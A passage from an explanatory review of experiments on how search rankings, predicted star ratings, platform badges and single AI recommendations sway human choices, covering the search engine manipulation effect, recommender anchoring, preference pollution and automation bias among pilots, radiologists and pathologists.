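It is also hard to say that the people who switched chose badly, because the top restaurant overall was second for food and many of them probably gave up little. Larrick worries that people will go to extra trouble for a tiny difference, such as driving 20 miles further for a place with 4.7 stars instead of 4.5. People who see the scores as well as the ranks can tell how small the difference is, but they may not take it into account.

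The basketball study found a related pattern outside the laboratory. In 70 years of votes for the best players of the season, sports journalists favoured players who led the league in points, assists or rebounds over players with similar overall records who didn't lead in any of these. This is weaker evidence, since the journalists may have thought leading the league was an achievement in itself.

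People also seem to judge a ranked option by how many others are above it. Vanderbilt University's *Why Shorter Lists Win* (2026) describes experiments in which participants preferred a candidate ranked third out of 12 to one ranked sixth out of 24, although both are a quarter of the way down their lists. If this carries over to booking sites, a hotel that is sixth of 24 in a city would look better as third of 12 in its district, even though the hotel is the same. The preference is a mistake only if the two lists are equally strong, since third place in a strong list of 12 may well be worth more than sixth in a weak list of 24.

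### Search rankings and undecided voters

The largest and most disputed reordering experiments are about politics. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*, tested whether the order of search results could change how people would vote. In four of their five experiments, Americans who mostly knew little about the candidates chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott in a past Australian election. They then researched the two on a mock search engine and chose again. One group saw pages favourable to Gillard first, another saw pages favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. The fifth experiment used undecided voters in India during the 2014 national election, with one group for each of three candidates.

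Epstein (2023) reprinted the full paper in testimony to the US Senate. The paper's main measure, "vote manipulation power", is the percentage increase in the number of people who chose the candidate that their search results favoured. This percentage can make the effect sound larger than it is, so the table also gives the increase in percentage points. The middle columns leave out the control groups.

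| Experiment | Participants | Chose the favoured candidate before | After | Reported increase | In percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 102 | 31 of 68 | 46 of 68 | 48.4% | 22 |
| Laboratory 2 | 102 | 30 of 68 | 49 of 68 | 63.3% | 28 |
| Laboratory 3 | 102 | 30 of 68 | 41 of 68 | 36.7% | 16 |
| Online, US | 2,100 | 701 of 1,400 | 961 of 1,400 | 37.1% | 19 |
| During the Indian election | 2,150 | about a third | – | 10.6% | about 3.5 |

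The Indian figure in percentage points is an estimate. Because people were randomly assigned to results favouring one of three candidates, on average a third of them would initially prefer the candidate their results favoured, and 10.6% of a third is about 3.5 percentage points.

The online effect is large however it is measured. Before searching, 45% of each biased group preferred Gillard. Afterwards, 70% preferred her in the group whose results favoured Gillard, and 33% in the group whose results favoured Abbott. The sample was large enough to make chance an implausible explanation. The laboratory results are much less reliable. In the first experiment, 14 of the 15 additional votes came from the Gillard group, where only 8 of the 34 members happened to prefer Gillard at the start. Epstein and Robertson say that small samples from one city may have exaggerated the effect.

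The drop in India is probably the most important result for anyone worried about real elections. Voters there were in the middle of a campaign and rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10, compared with an average of 1.9 among the Americans. Within the American sample, too, people who knew the candidates better shifted about half as much as those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson raised the Indian figure from 10.6% to 19.8% by excluding 56 people who had moved against the favoured candidate. The 10.6% figure is the better one to use, because removing people based on how they responded would make nearly any experiment look stronger.

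The same caution applies to the claim that biased results can shift as many as 80% of some groups. That figure is for moderate Republicans in the online experiment, who shifted the most of the many overlapping groups that Epstein and Robertson examined. People who noticed the bias shifted more (45.0%) than those who didn't (36.3%). But only 120 people noticed, and the 95% confidence interval for their shift runs from 32.4% to 57.6%, so the two groups may not have differed. The comparison is weak evidence that noticing the bias increases its effect, though it gives no sign that noticing protects people.

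These results may not be evidence of automation bias. Participants spent most of their time on the first page of results, and those in the biased groups mostly read pages that supported one side. Someone who reads several articles in praise of Gillard and then prefers Gillard has responded to the articles. The order determined what participants read, as in the attention explanation, but here the reading changed their opinions as well as their clicks. Epstein's group gives trust a bigger role. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) proposes that everyday searches for simple facts, where the top result is nearly always right, teach people to trust top results on open questions too. This is plausible, but these experiments don't isolate the effect of trust. A researcher could do so by having everyone read the same pages and varying only their rank in the search results.

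Later experiments found similar effects, though much of the work is by the same group. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested 1,137 Americans without strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. Participants again saw search results in one of two opposite orders or an alternating one. The number of people holding the favoured opinion rose by 25.0% for artificial intelligence, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for the origins of homosexuality. The first figure represents a rise from 124 to 155 of 246 people, or about 13 percentage points. In the artificial intelligence experiment, which did not disguise the bias, about 38% of people in the biased groups noticed it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), also from Epstein's group, reports a 44.1% increase in a standard version of the election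 experiment with 208 people. Epstein and Li cite 15 publications as full or partial replications of the 2015 study, but at least eight of these appear elsewhere in their paper as the group's own work.

The replications make it fairly safe to believe that the order of results can shift uncommitted people's preferences in a single session. They don't support Epstein's larger claims, such as his argument in an article for ProMarket that Google has probably been deciding more than 25% of the world's national elections. For that to be true, Google's real results would have to favour one candidate consistently, which no experiment with a mock search engine can establish. People's stated preferences would also have to last until election day, and the effect would have to be large enough to matter during a real campaign. The one experiment that tested this last condition found a shift of about 3.5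 points, among undecided voters only, a few minutes after they had searched.

### Short sessions and small stakes

The search-cost account predicts that people will look further down a list when the choice matters more, but none of the search experiments varied the stakes. A student who clicks on the wrong page about Java loses a few seconds, whereas a traveller who books the wrong hotel loses money, and a company that hires the wrong person may lose much more. The 41% from Dublin therefore should not be used to estimate how many people would book the worst of ten hotels. A 2026 shopping experiment, discussed later with the work on AI assistants, found only a weak effect of placement.

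Participants in the search-click experiments also had reason to trust the rankings before the experiments began. They believed they were using Google or another familiar search engine, which had given them good results for years, so it was fairly reasonable to keep following it for an hour after it secretly got worse. Fong and colleagues found that people took several rounds to adjust when an informative order became random, and a session of ten or sixteen questions may end before people adjust much. The experiments don't show whether people would still favour the top place after a month of bad rankings, which is important for a site whose ranking slowly deteriorates.

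For opinions, the effect may instead grow over time. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), also from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to content with the same bias produces increasingly large shifts. Someone who reads one-sided material about a candidate may never get a correction, whereas a searcher with a question about Java can find out that a page doesn't answer it.

The samples were also small. The eye-tracking studies with altered orders had 16, 18 and 25 usable participants, nearly all students except in Guan and Cutrell's study. Samples of that size can reveal a large effect but can't distinguish 20 points from 50, and the Dublin and German results for the reversed list differ by about that much. The researchers also used plain pages of about ten links, with the adverts removed in the studies by Joachims and colleagues and by Schultheiß and colleagues. Real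 shopping pages add pictures, prices and star ratings, and many arrange products in a grid with no single order from top to bottom.

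## Experiments on star ratings and predicted scores

A score can influence people even after they have made their choice. Suppose the traveller has stayed at the Alder and the booking site asks for a rating. The traveller knows more about that night than any system could have predicted. If seeing the site's 4.7 stars still raises the traveller's rating, the score has changed how much they say they liked the hotel, rather than which hotel they picked.

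Ratings given after a trip are a cleaner test of anchoring than bookings. Travellers can sensibly give the stars some weight when they book, but a later rating is meant to be their own opinion, so the site's prediction should have little or no weight in it.

### Secretly altered predictions

The main experiments used a recommender system, software that predicts how much a person will like something they haven't tried. In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people predicted ratings, many of which the researchers had altered, and asked them to rate the item after watching or reading it. A 2011 workshop version, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, describes the three experiments in detail.

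In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars. Most of them saw a message that a recommender system had predicted they would give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars. The researchers had made up both numbers. Some people saw the message before the episode and others after it. For some, it added that the system was in an early stage of development and that the prediction was tentative. A control group saw no prediction and gave the episode an average of 3.22 stars.

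| Message | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before the episode, "early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

The two predictions were three stars apart, so a gap of 0.70 is a shift of about 0.23 stars per star of difference. Whether the message came before or after the episode made no measurable difference. The prediction therefore seems to influence people when they choose a rating, and the effect doesn't depend on the prediction changing their experience of watching.

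With the "early stages" wording, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Adomavicius and his co-authors conclude that people respond to how reliable a system seems, and that the effect is not purely numerical, unlike the one Tversky and Kahneman produced with a wheel of fortune. But the gap shrank by 0.45 stars, and the averages and spreads in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that change, so the change could be due to chance.

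The second experiment used a real recommender system. From 197 new participants' ratings of television shows, it predicted how they would rate shows they hadn't seen and picked one for each person to watch. Some people saw the true prediction, some saw it raised or lowered by 1.5 stars, and others saw no prediction. Ratings averaged 0.40 stars above the true prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group, a shift of about 0.17 stars for each star added to or subtracted from the prediction. People who saw the true prediction gave about the same average rating as people who saw none. Accurate predictions may still influence individual ratings, because a pull toward predictions that are right on average would leave the average unchanged.

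In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes with predicted ratings shown beside them. The researchers had raised or lowered 30 of the predictions by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars. On average, people's ratings moved by 0.35 stars for each star of distortion. The relationship was roughly linear up to 1.5 stars, so people did not start to reject the predictions as the distortion grew within that range. The correlation between the distortion and the shift in a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across individuals.

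*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, a 2022 review by Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues of their own work, gives 0.35 as the general figure. This matches the result of the joke experiment, but the television experiments imply a figure about half to two-thirds as large, possibly because people have firmer opinions about a show they have just watched for 20 minutes than about the thirtieth joke in a row.

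This difference can change which option a person chooses. The shift per star corresponds to w, the weight on the score in the weighted-average formula for anchoring. In the earlier example, the Alder overtakes the Birch only if w is above one-third. The joke figure is just high enough for that to happen, but both television figures are too low.

These experiments leave open whether people liked the items more or only used the rating scale differently. The meaning of "three stars" is unclear, and someone who sees a prediction of 4.5 may conclude that other people rate generously. A follow-up, *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), avoids this problem by measuring what people would pay instead of how they rate. Participants saw predicted ratings for songs, some of which the researchers had altered, and could buy each song at a price they named between 0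 and 99 cents. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, one extra star in the predicted rating raised the price people would pay by almost 20%.

The effect persisted when people had to listen to a sample of the song first. Careless answering is an unlikely explanation, since people were naming prices for real purchases and couldn't simply copy a number of stars into a price in cents. But the effect is weaker evidence of bias than the television ratings, because it would be sensible to give the prediction some weight. A good prediction might indicate how much someone will enjoy a song on the tenth hearing, which a short sample doesn't.

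Nearly all of this work measured people's responses immediately. Adomavicius and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about whether a prediction's influence lasts for a day, a week or a month.

### Recommendation lists without scores

Many sites recommend items without showing a predicted rating. They often show a top-N list of the N items that the system expects a person to like most, or of those with the highest average ratings from other users. In *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2021) ran three laboratory experiments to test whether such lists also bias people's later ratings.

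The researchers could not use their earlier method of comparing high predictions with low ones, because the opposite of a top-N list is a list of the worst items, which no real site would recommend. Instead, they compared lists they identified as top-N lists with lists they did not, and lists that showed predicted ratings with lists that didn't.

The top-N lists alone produced no discernible bias in people's ratings, whether the lists were personalised or based on other users' averages. When the researchers added numerical ratings to the items, the usual bias returned.

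This result is compatible with the large effect of order on clicks in the search experiments, because those experiments measured what people chose to open before they knew what was inside. In the top-N experiments, people were rating something they had already experienced, and the list gave them little reason to revise their opinion. Similarly, a traveller may book the Alder because it is at the top of the list and then rate it fairly after a bad night's sleep.

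A predicted score such as "4.7" differs from a place on a recommended list because people asked for a star rating can give the score as their answer. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found support for this idea when they varied how they displayed predictions. Graphics biased numerical ratings less than numbers did, though no display removed the bias. The matching scale can't fully explain the bias, because the stars also affected the prices people named for songs.

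The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. In the television experiments, the high and low predictions were three stars apart, while being on a top-N list may only imply a prediction about one star above average. If ratings rose as much per predicted star as they did in the television experiments, the list would raise them by about 0.2 stars, which is easy to miss. The experiments that found no effect also tested only whether an item was on a recommended list, not its position. They therefore don't rule out that the first item gets higher ratings than the fifth, or that a "#1" label, which affected choices in Chun and Larrick's restaurant experiment, also affects later ratings.

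### When a system learns from its own influence

Recommender systems use people's ratings to improve their predictions. If the predictions have already influenced the ratings, the system is partly learning from its own predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues call this influence "preference pollution". They define it as an effect of recommendations on the preferences people state after consuming an item, when everyone assumes there is no such effect.

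Suppose viewers would give a show 3.0 stars if they saw no prediction, but the system predicts 4.0. If their ratings move 0.35 stars for each star of error, they will give it 3.35. An engineer who compares the prediction with these ratings will measure an error of 0.65 stars instead of the true 1.0, and so overestimate the system's accuracy.

The system now treats 3.35 as the true rating. If it predicts 3.35 for the next group of similar viewers, they report about 3.12, and the group after that reports about 3.04. In this simple case, pollution only delays the correction to 3.0, which would have taken one round with unbiased ratings.

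The delay can be much longer if the system's first prediction is too low. If it predicts 2.0 stars for the same show, few people will watch it, and those who do will report 2.65. The system will then have little new data to correct itself with. Adomavicius and colleagues treat this lack of ratings as a separate bias, since recommendations determine which items people try and therefore which ones they rate. The two biases can reinforce each other.

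In *Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance*, Zhou, Zhang and Adomavicius (2022) examined how biased ratings affect a recommender system over time. They found that the harm grew faster than the bias and was greatest for less popular and less distinctive items. Deliberately distorting the predictions made the harm much worse and had long-lasting effects on what users consumed, even when the distortion covered only a few items for a short time. This is worrying because a platform can profit from promoting particular items.

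Pollution also makes it harder to judge whether people were right to follow a ranking. A researcher might use guests' later ratings to decide whether the Alder was better than the Birch, but if the guests had seen the site's scores, the researcher would partly be checking the scores against themselves.

### Votes from other people

The stars on most shopping sites are averages of customers' ratings, not predictions for one person. Adomavicius and colleagues describe an experiment with jokes in which the two kinds of score biased people's ratings by about the same amount. Showing both had no more effect than showing one, and people who saw both seemed to give more weight to the personalised prediction.

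Average ratings create a feedback loop, because each person's rating becomes part of the score the next person sees. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested this on a social news site where users vote comments up or down. They randomly gave some comments a positive first vote and others a negative one, so the first vote did not depend on the comment's quality.

A positive first vote made later positive votes 32% more likely and raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average. A negative first vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a post about the experiment, that some users followed the negative vote while others corrected it, and that the two responses cancelled out.

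System predictions did not consistently show this asymmetry. In the second television experiment, lowered predictions pulled ratings down about as much as raised predictions pulled them up. One possible reason for the difference is that users of the news site saw a negative vote as unfair to the commenter and voted to correct it. The effect of a positive vote also varied by topic and by whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy, a relationship that has no equivalent for a predicted score.

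The 25% can't be compared directly with the 0.35 stars from the joke experiment. In the laboratory, each person responded once to a fixed prediction, whereas on the news site the effects of many votes built on one another. People on the news site could also choose not to vote, so the total could change because more people or different people voted, even if nobody's opinion changed. According to Taylor, the random votes drew more attention and more voting, but there was little sign that they attracted unusually positive or negative voters. Groups of users cast a different proportion of positive votes than they otherwise would have, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

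### Recommendation marks

Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How Do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tested recommendation marks and scores together in a choice with real financial consequences. Older Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme, can buy prescription-drug plans from competing private insurers. For 2017, Californians had 22 to choose from.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,185 patients of a California medical group to one of three arms. The control arm got links to public resources and a reminder to review their cover. The other two arms had access to an online tool that listed every plan with its official quality rating and its estimated cost based on the person's drugs. In both versions of the tool, an algorithm ordered the plans by an expert score that combined cost and quality. The "information only" version did not show this score, while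 the "information plus expert" version showed it and marked the top three plans "recommended for you".

Both versions listed the plans in the same order, so any difference between them must come from the score and the mark, though the trial can't separate the effects of those two. The expert score added no new facts about the plans, since everyone who used the tool could see the cost and quality ratings behind it.

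| Outcome | Control | Information only | Information plus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a different plan | 28% | +1 point | +8 points |
| Chose one of the top three plans | 39% | about +5 points | about +6 points |
| Reduction in expected cost | $112 | about $50 more | $94 more |

The recommendation clearly increased switching compared with the control arm, but the evidence that it increased switching more than information alone is weaker (significant only at the 10% level). It is less clear that people moved to the recommended plans. The share choosing one of the top three plans rose by almost the same amount with the recommendation as with information alone, and neither increase was statistically significant. Many people already had one of these plans, and the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the recommendation on choosing them.

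People in the "information plus expert" arm were 8 percentage points more likely than the control group to spend over an hour on their choice, and they used the tool more intensively than people who had the version without recommendations. So the mark also doesn't seem to have replaced people's own checking, contrary to what automation bias would predict. The advice seems to have prompted at least some of them to start shopping.

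Bundorf and colleagues go further and argue that the algorithm changed what people valued. They fitted a model to the choices and estimated that people with information alone would pay $740 for an extra star of official quality, while people who also saw the recommendations would pay $257 less. The expert score favoured cheap plans, so people may have adopted its emphasis on cost. But the model has no separate term for the "recommended for you" mark. If some people picked a plan only because it was marked, their choices would appear in the model as a change in how much they cared about cost and quality.

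The participants were also unusual. They came from a wealthy area, and even in the control group 28% switched plans, compared with about 10% nationally. Bundorf and colleagues estimate that the people the tool would have influenced most were the least likely to sign up for the trial.

Experiments on shopping badges have had far more participants. In *The Value of Platform Endorsement*, Bairathi, Zhang and Lambrecht (2024) analysed a 27-day experiment in which a website for hiring freelancers randomly divided 598,772 users into two groups. One group saw a badge on certain services in the search results, with at most one badge per page, while the other saw none. The website used the same ranking algorithm for both groups.

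Among users whose searches returned at least one eligible service, the badge increased clicks on the endorsed services by 25.0% and orders by 40.6%. Restricting the analysis to these users left the two groups slightly unbalanced, so the researchers corrected for this by weighting. The simple comparison of all users also shows significantly more orders for endorsed services.

Orders for endorsed services rose 40.6% from a low base. Total orders rose by 3.1%, and endorsed services accounted for a third of the increase. This implies that their share of all orders rose from about 2.5% to 3.5%. Most users who saw a badge and placed an order still hired someone else.

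Orders rose more than clicks, so orders per click on the endorsed services went up by about 12%. The badge appeared only in the search results, not on a service's own page. It may still have influenced people as they compared the services they had opened, or it may have attracted clicks from people who were more ready to buy.

In a later summary, *One Badge, Many Winners*, Bairathi and her co-authors report that services in the same row as the one with the badge, or in the rows directly above and below, lost clicks and orders. Services farther away gained, and orders for services without the badge rose by 2.2% overall. The nearby losses suggest that the badge drew attention away from the services around it. The researchers attribute the wider gains to users forming a better opinion of the whole site, because those who saw a badge in one category also bought more in categories where they had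 seen none.

The experiment measured clicks and orders, not whether buyers were better off, so it is uncertain whether the badge led anyone to a worse choice. The site had endorsed services partly for their quality, and these had slightly higher ratings and more than twice as many ratings, but also higher prices. To detect over-reliance, a researcher would have to put the badge on services that didn't deserve it.

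In *How Platform Endorsement Shapes Consumer Search and Choice in Online Retail*, Lill, Gallitz and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing this with "Amazon's Choice", a badge Amazon puts on about 1.3% of products. They collected more than 200,000 search results over 50 days and found that the badge went disproportionately to products that were cheaper, had higher ratings, or came from Amazon's own stock or warehouses. They then used a browser extension to hide the badge or move it to another product while people shopped on the live site.

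According to *The Power of the Badge*, a summary of the paper, people were 15.8 percentage points more likely to click on a product with the badge than on others, and 11.6 points more likely to add it to their basket. When the extension hid or moved the badge, 53% of the click advantage and 42% of the basket advantage remained. About 8 of the 15.8 points therefore seem to reflect the product's price, ratings and place in the results. The other 7 or so are the best available estimate of the badge's own effect on a crowded page. Lill and colleagues warn that their estimates of the badge's effects are uncertain, so its true contribution could be well above or below half.

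## Experiments on automation bias with a single recommendation

A single recommendation is in effect a ranked list with one entry. Position in the list can't affect the choice, so the person either accepts the suggestion or works out a different answer. Most experiments on automation bias use single recommendations, usually including some that are deliberately wrong.

### Students and pilots with a fallible aid

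*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported the founding experiment, in which students did a simulated flight task with or without an automated aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions about 65% of the time.

In the study by Skitka and colleagues, students without the aid outperformed those who had it only on the events where the aid failed. The aid helped slightly on the rest, as Skitka notes, so its overall value depends on how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. The study's summary leaves out this distinction and concludes that students without the aid did better.

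Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented the results as a warning about modern cockpits. Students in a basic simulator are a weak guide to what pilots do, but Mosier, Skitka and Heers ran a similar test with pilots of computerised aircraft, some of whom made the same kinds of error. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there, so people's own accounts of what they checked are unreliable.

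Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that when operators miss an event because the aid was silent, the cause is often complicated reasoning under uncertainty rather than complacency, and that such errors depend on the particular case, the operator's skill and the tool's design. Suppose something goes wrong in one minute out of ten, and an aid announces 94% of these events and never raises a false alarm. When the aid is silent, the chance that something has gone wrong is only about 0.7%. An operator with other work to do may sensibly check the gauges less often, and will then miss many of the few events the aid misses.

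### Radiologists, pathologists and physicians

Professionals also follow wrong advice in their own field. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each one looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from a fictitious AI, and the researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

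These gaps are very large, but they combine the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. The study can't separate the two because the radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. A third of the gap would then be a benefit, though the harm would still be serious.

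The experiment also can't show whether a real system would do more harm than good, since the researchers chose how often the suggestions were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI-assisted diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings was no worse. Radiologists may follow a large share of a system's errors and still do better with it if those errors are rare.

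In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a real AI that made its own mistakes, and measured automation bias and anchoring separately. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with the AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit.

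To measure automation bias, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided answers (7%), someone who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, the AI led someone from the wrong side to the right one. Switching did slightly more harm than good by this measure, but the average error across all estimates fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0, so the AI helped overall.

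The 7% is a share of all answers, including those where the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone, so the rate among cases where the AI was wrong must be higher.

For anchoring, they fitted a version of the weighted average described earlier:

aided estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

The weight of 0.44 on the AI is larger than the 0.35 from the experiment with jokes, but it isn't necessarily excessive. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and makes independent errors, the best weight is about 0.5.

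The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence, because some of the shift could come from looking at the image a second time. Suppose the true figure is 40% and a pathologist's first estimate is 20%. The second estimate will probably be nearer 40%, and so nearer an accurate AI's estimate, even if the pathologist never sees the AI's estimate. A group that estimated twice without the AI would have shown how much of the shift was due to the second look. However, people also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though less strongly. A second look doesn't easily explain that, so at least part of the anchoring is probably real.

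The evidence on language models is more limited. Sánchez's review describes a randomized trial in which a model's incorrect advice misled physicians even though they had training in AI literacy. The review treats this finding as preliminary because the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. In another trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would have done much better by following it more.

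### The effort of correcting a suggestion

People may accept a wrong suggestion because correcting it takes work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 online workers, who checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each figure supposedly came from an AI, and the workers had to mark it as correct or incorrect. Half of them also had to correct each figure they marked as incorrect.

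This extra step made people less willing to reject the AI's figures, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher than the other group's (68% against 66%), but a model that controlled for the workers' characteristics found no significant difference. With a different mix of right and wrong figures, the same reluctance to reject could have raised or lowered accuracy.

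People's ability to check the suggestions mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the accounting rules to recognise. Many of the workers who accepted these last errors probably didn't know the right answer and would have struggled without an AI too, but Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions for comparison.

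Workers who had expressed a more favourable attitude to AI in a survey a week earlier were less accurate, mainly because they accepted more errors. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the result is only a correlation, since attitudes may go with other traits that affect accuracy. Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people treated the next seven. People who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less.

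### When people reject good advice

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people can also rely too little on algorithms. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it was more accurate than the human alternative.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found no aversion to algorithmic predictions. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants could get predictions from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. They chose the model 66% of the time when they had to submit its prediction unchanged, and 73% when they could adjust it. They also stayed closer to the model's predictions than to the other person's, although the two sets of predictions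 were nearly identical.

This isn't a direct contradiction, because no participant in the Zurich experiment learned how accurate any prediction had been. People may be happy to use an algorithm until they see it fail.

Participants were less likely to adjust the predictions with the largest errors, and their adjustments made the results less accurate overall. Sele and Chugunova treat this as a warning about human oversight. The warning is fair, but participants may have missed the large errors because they couldn't tell how well a pupil did, rather than because they deferred to the predictions.

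In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) used one task to measure how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the other group. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials.

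Much of the 45% may reflect agreement with the AI rather than aversion to it. Everyone had five easier rounds, and about four in nine of these included AI advice, which comes to roughly 1,560 trials for the public and 520 for the cadets. The percentages are based on 1,592 and 516 trials, so they seem to cover nearly every easier round with AI advice, including those where the person already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change.

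The figures for wrong advice are also shares of all these trials, which makes them look small. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%.

They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better record. The cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely above guessing, and so had more reason to take advice. Practice scores did not predict errors in the statistical model, but they are a rough measure of skill because they came from only five rounds. The public also took part three years earlier, in 2022, so the groups differed in more than training.

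### Advice that fits a stereotype

People may accept advice when it matches what they already believe, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call selective adherence. In experiments in the Netherlands, they found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert, and concluded there was no automation bias. In one experiment, however, people followed a negative prediction more readily when it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

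The study used an unusual test for automation bias, which was whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a person. Someone who accepted every prediction from both without checking would show no bias on this test. The result therefore shows that people gave the algorithm no special deference, but not that they checked its advice.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found no selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch benefits system had made officials more careful. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

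Some support comes from an American experiment by Green and Chen on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, described in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). Participants were more influenced by an algorithm when it rated Black defendants as high-risk and white defendants as low-risk.

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) looked for automation bias in hiring. They showed 260 German speakers, most with no experience of recruitment, eight applicants for each of two jobs. Each applicant had a score out of 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm, and participants could change the scores. Half of the participants saw fair scores. The other half saw scores that placed applicants with Turkish names about 10 points below equally qualified applicants with German names.

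Only 54 of the 130 people who saw the biased scores said that the algorithm favoured Germans. Fifteen of the 130 who saw fair scores said the same, so some of the 54 may have been guessing. People changed the biased scores more than the fair ones, and mostly in the right direction. Compared with the changes made to fair scores, their corrections closed an average of about 4 points of the 10-point unfair gap, leaving most of it in place. Participants therefore seem to have noticed that individual scores were wrong more often than they recognised a pattern.

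Selective adherence is a reasonable idea with mixed support, and the evidence for it in this experiment is weak. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach correlated three measures of attitudes toward Turkish people with the size of the changes in each of the two hiring rounds. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and it was small (r = −0.156). Its p-value of 0.012 fits a sample of all 260 participants, so the calculation seems to include people who saw fair scores and had no bias to correct.

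### Why the results differ

Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias (one is listed twice) and four that did not. They suggest the difference is mostly due to who took part. Many of the studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. All four that did not find it used professionals doing tasks from their own work.

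One of the four, *A case for humans-in-the-loop* by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), has the advantage of using real decisions. Because of a technical fault, a risk-scoring tool for child-welfare cases had displayed some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, apparently because they had other information about the families.

But a dozen studies are too few to establish the rule, and the mammogram experiment doesn't fit it. The radiologists were doing a task from their own work, yet when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time. They may have been less careful than they would be at work because the experiment involved no real patients.

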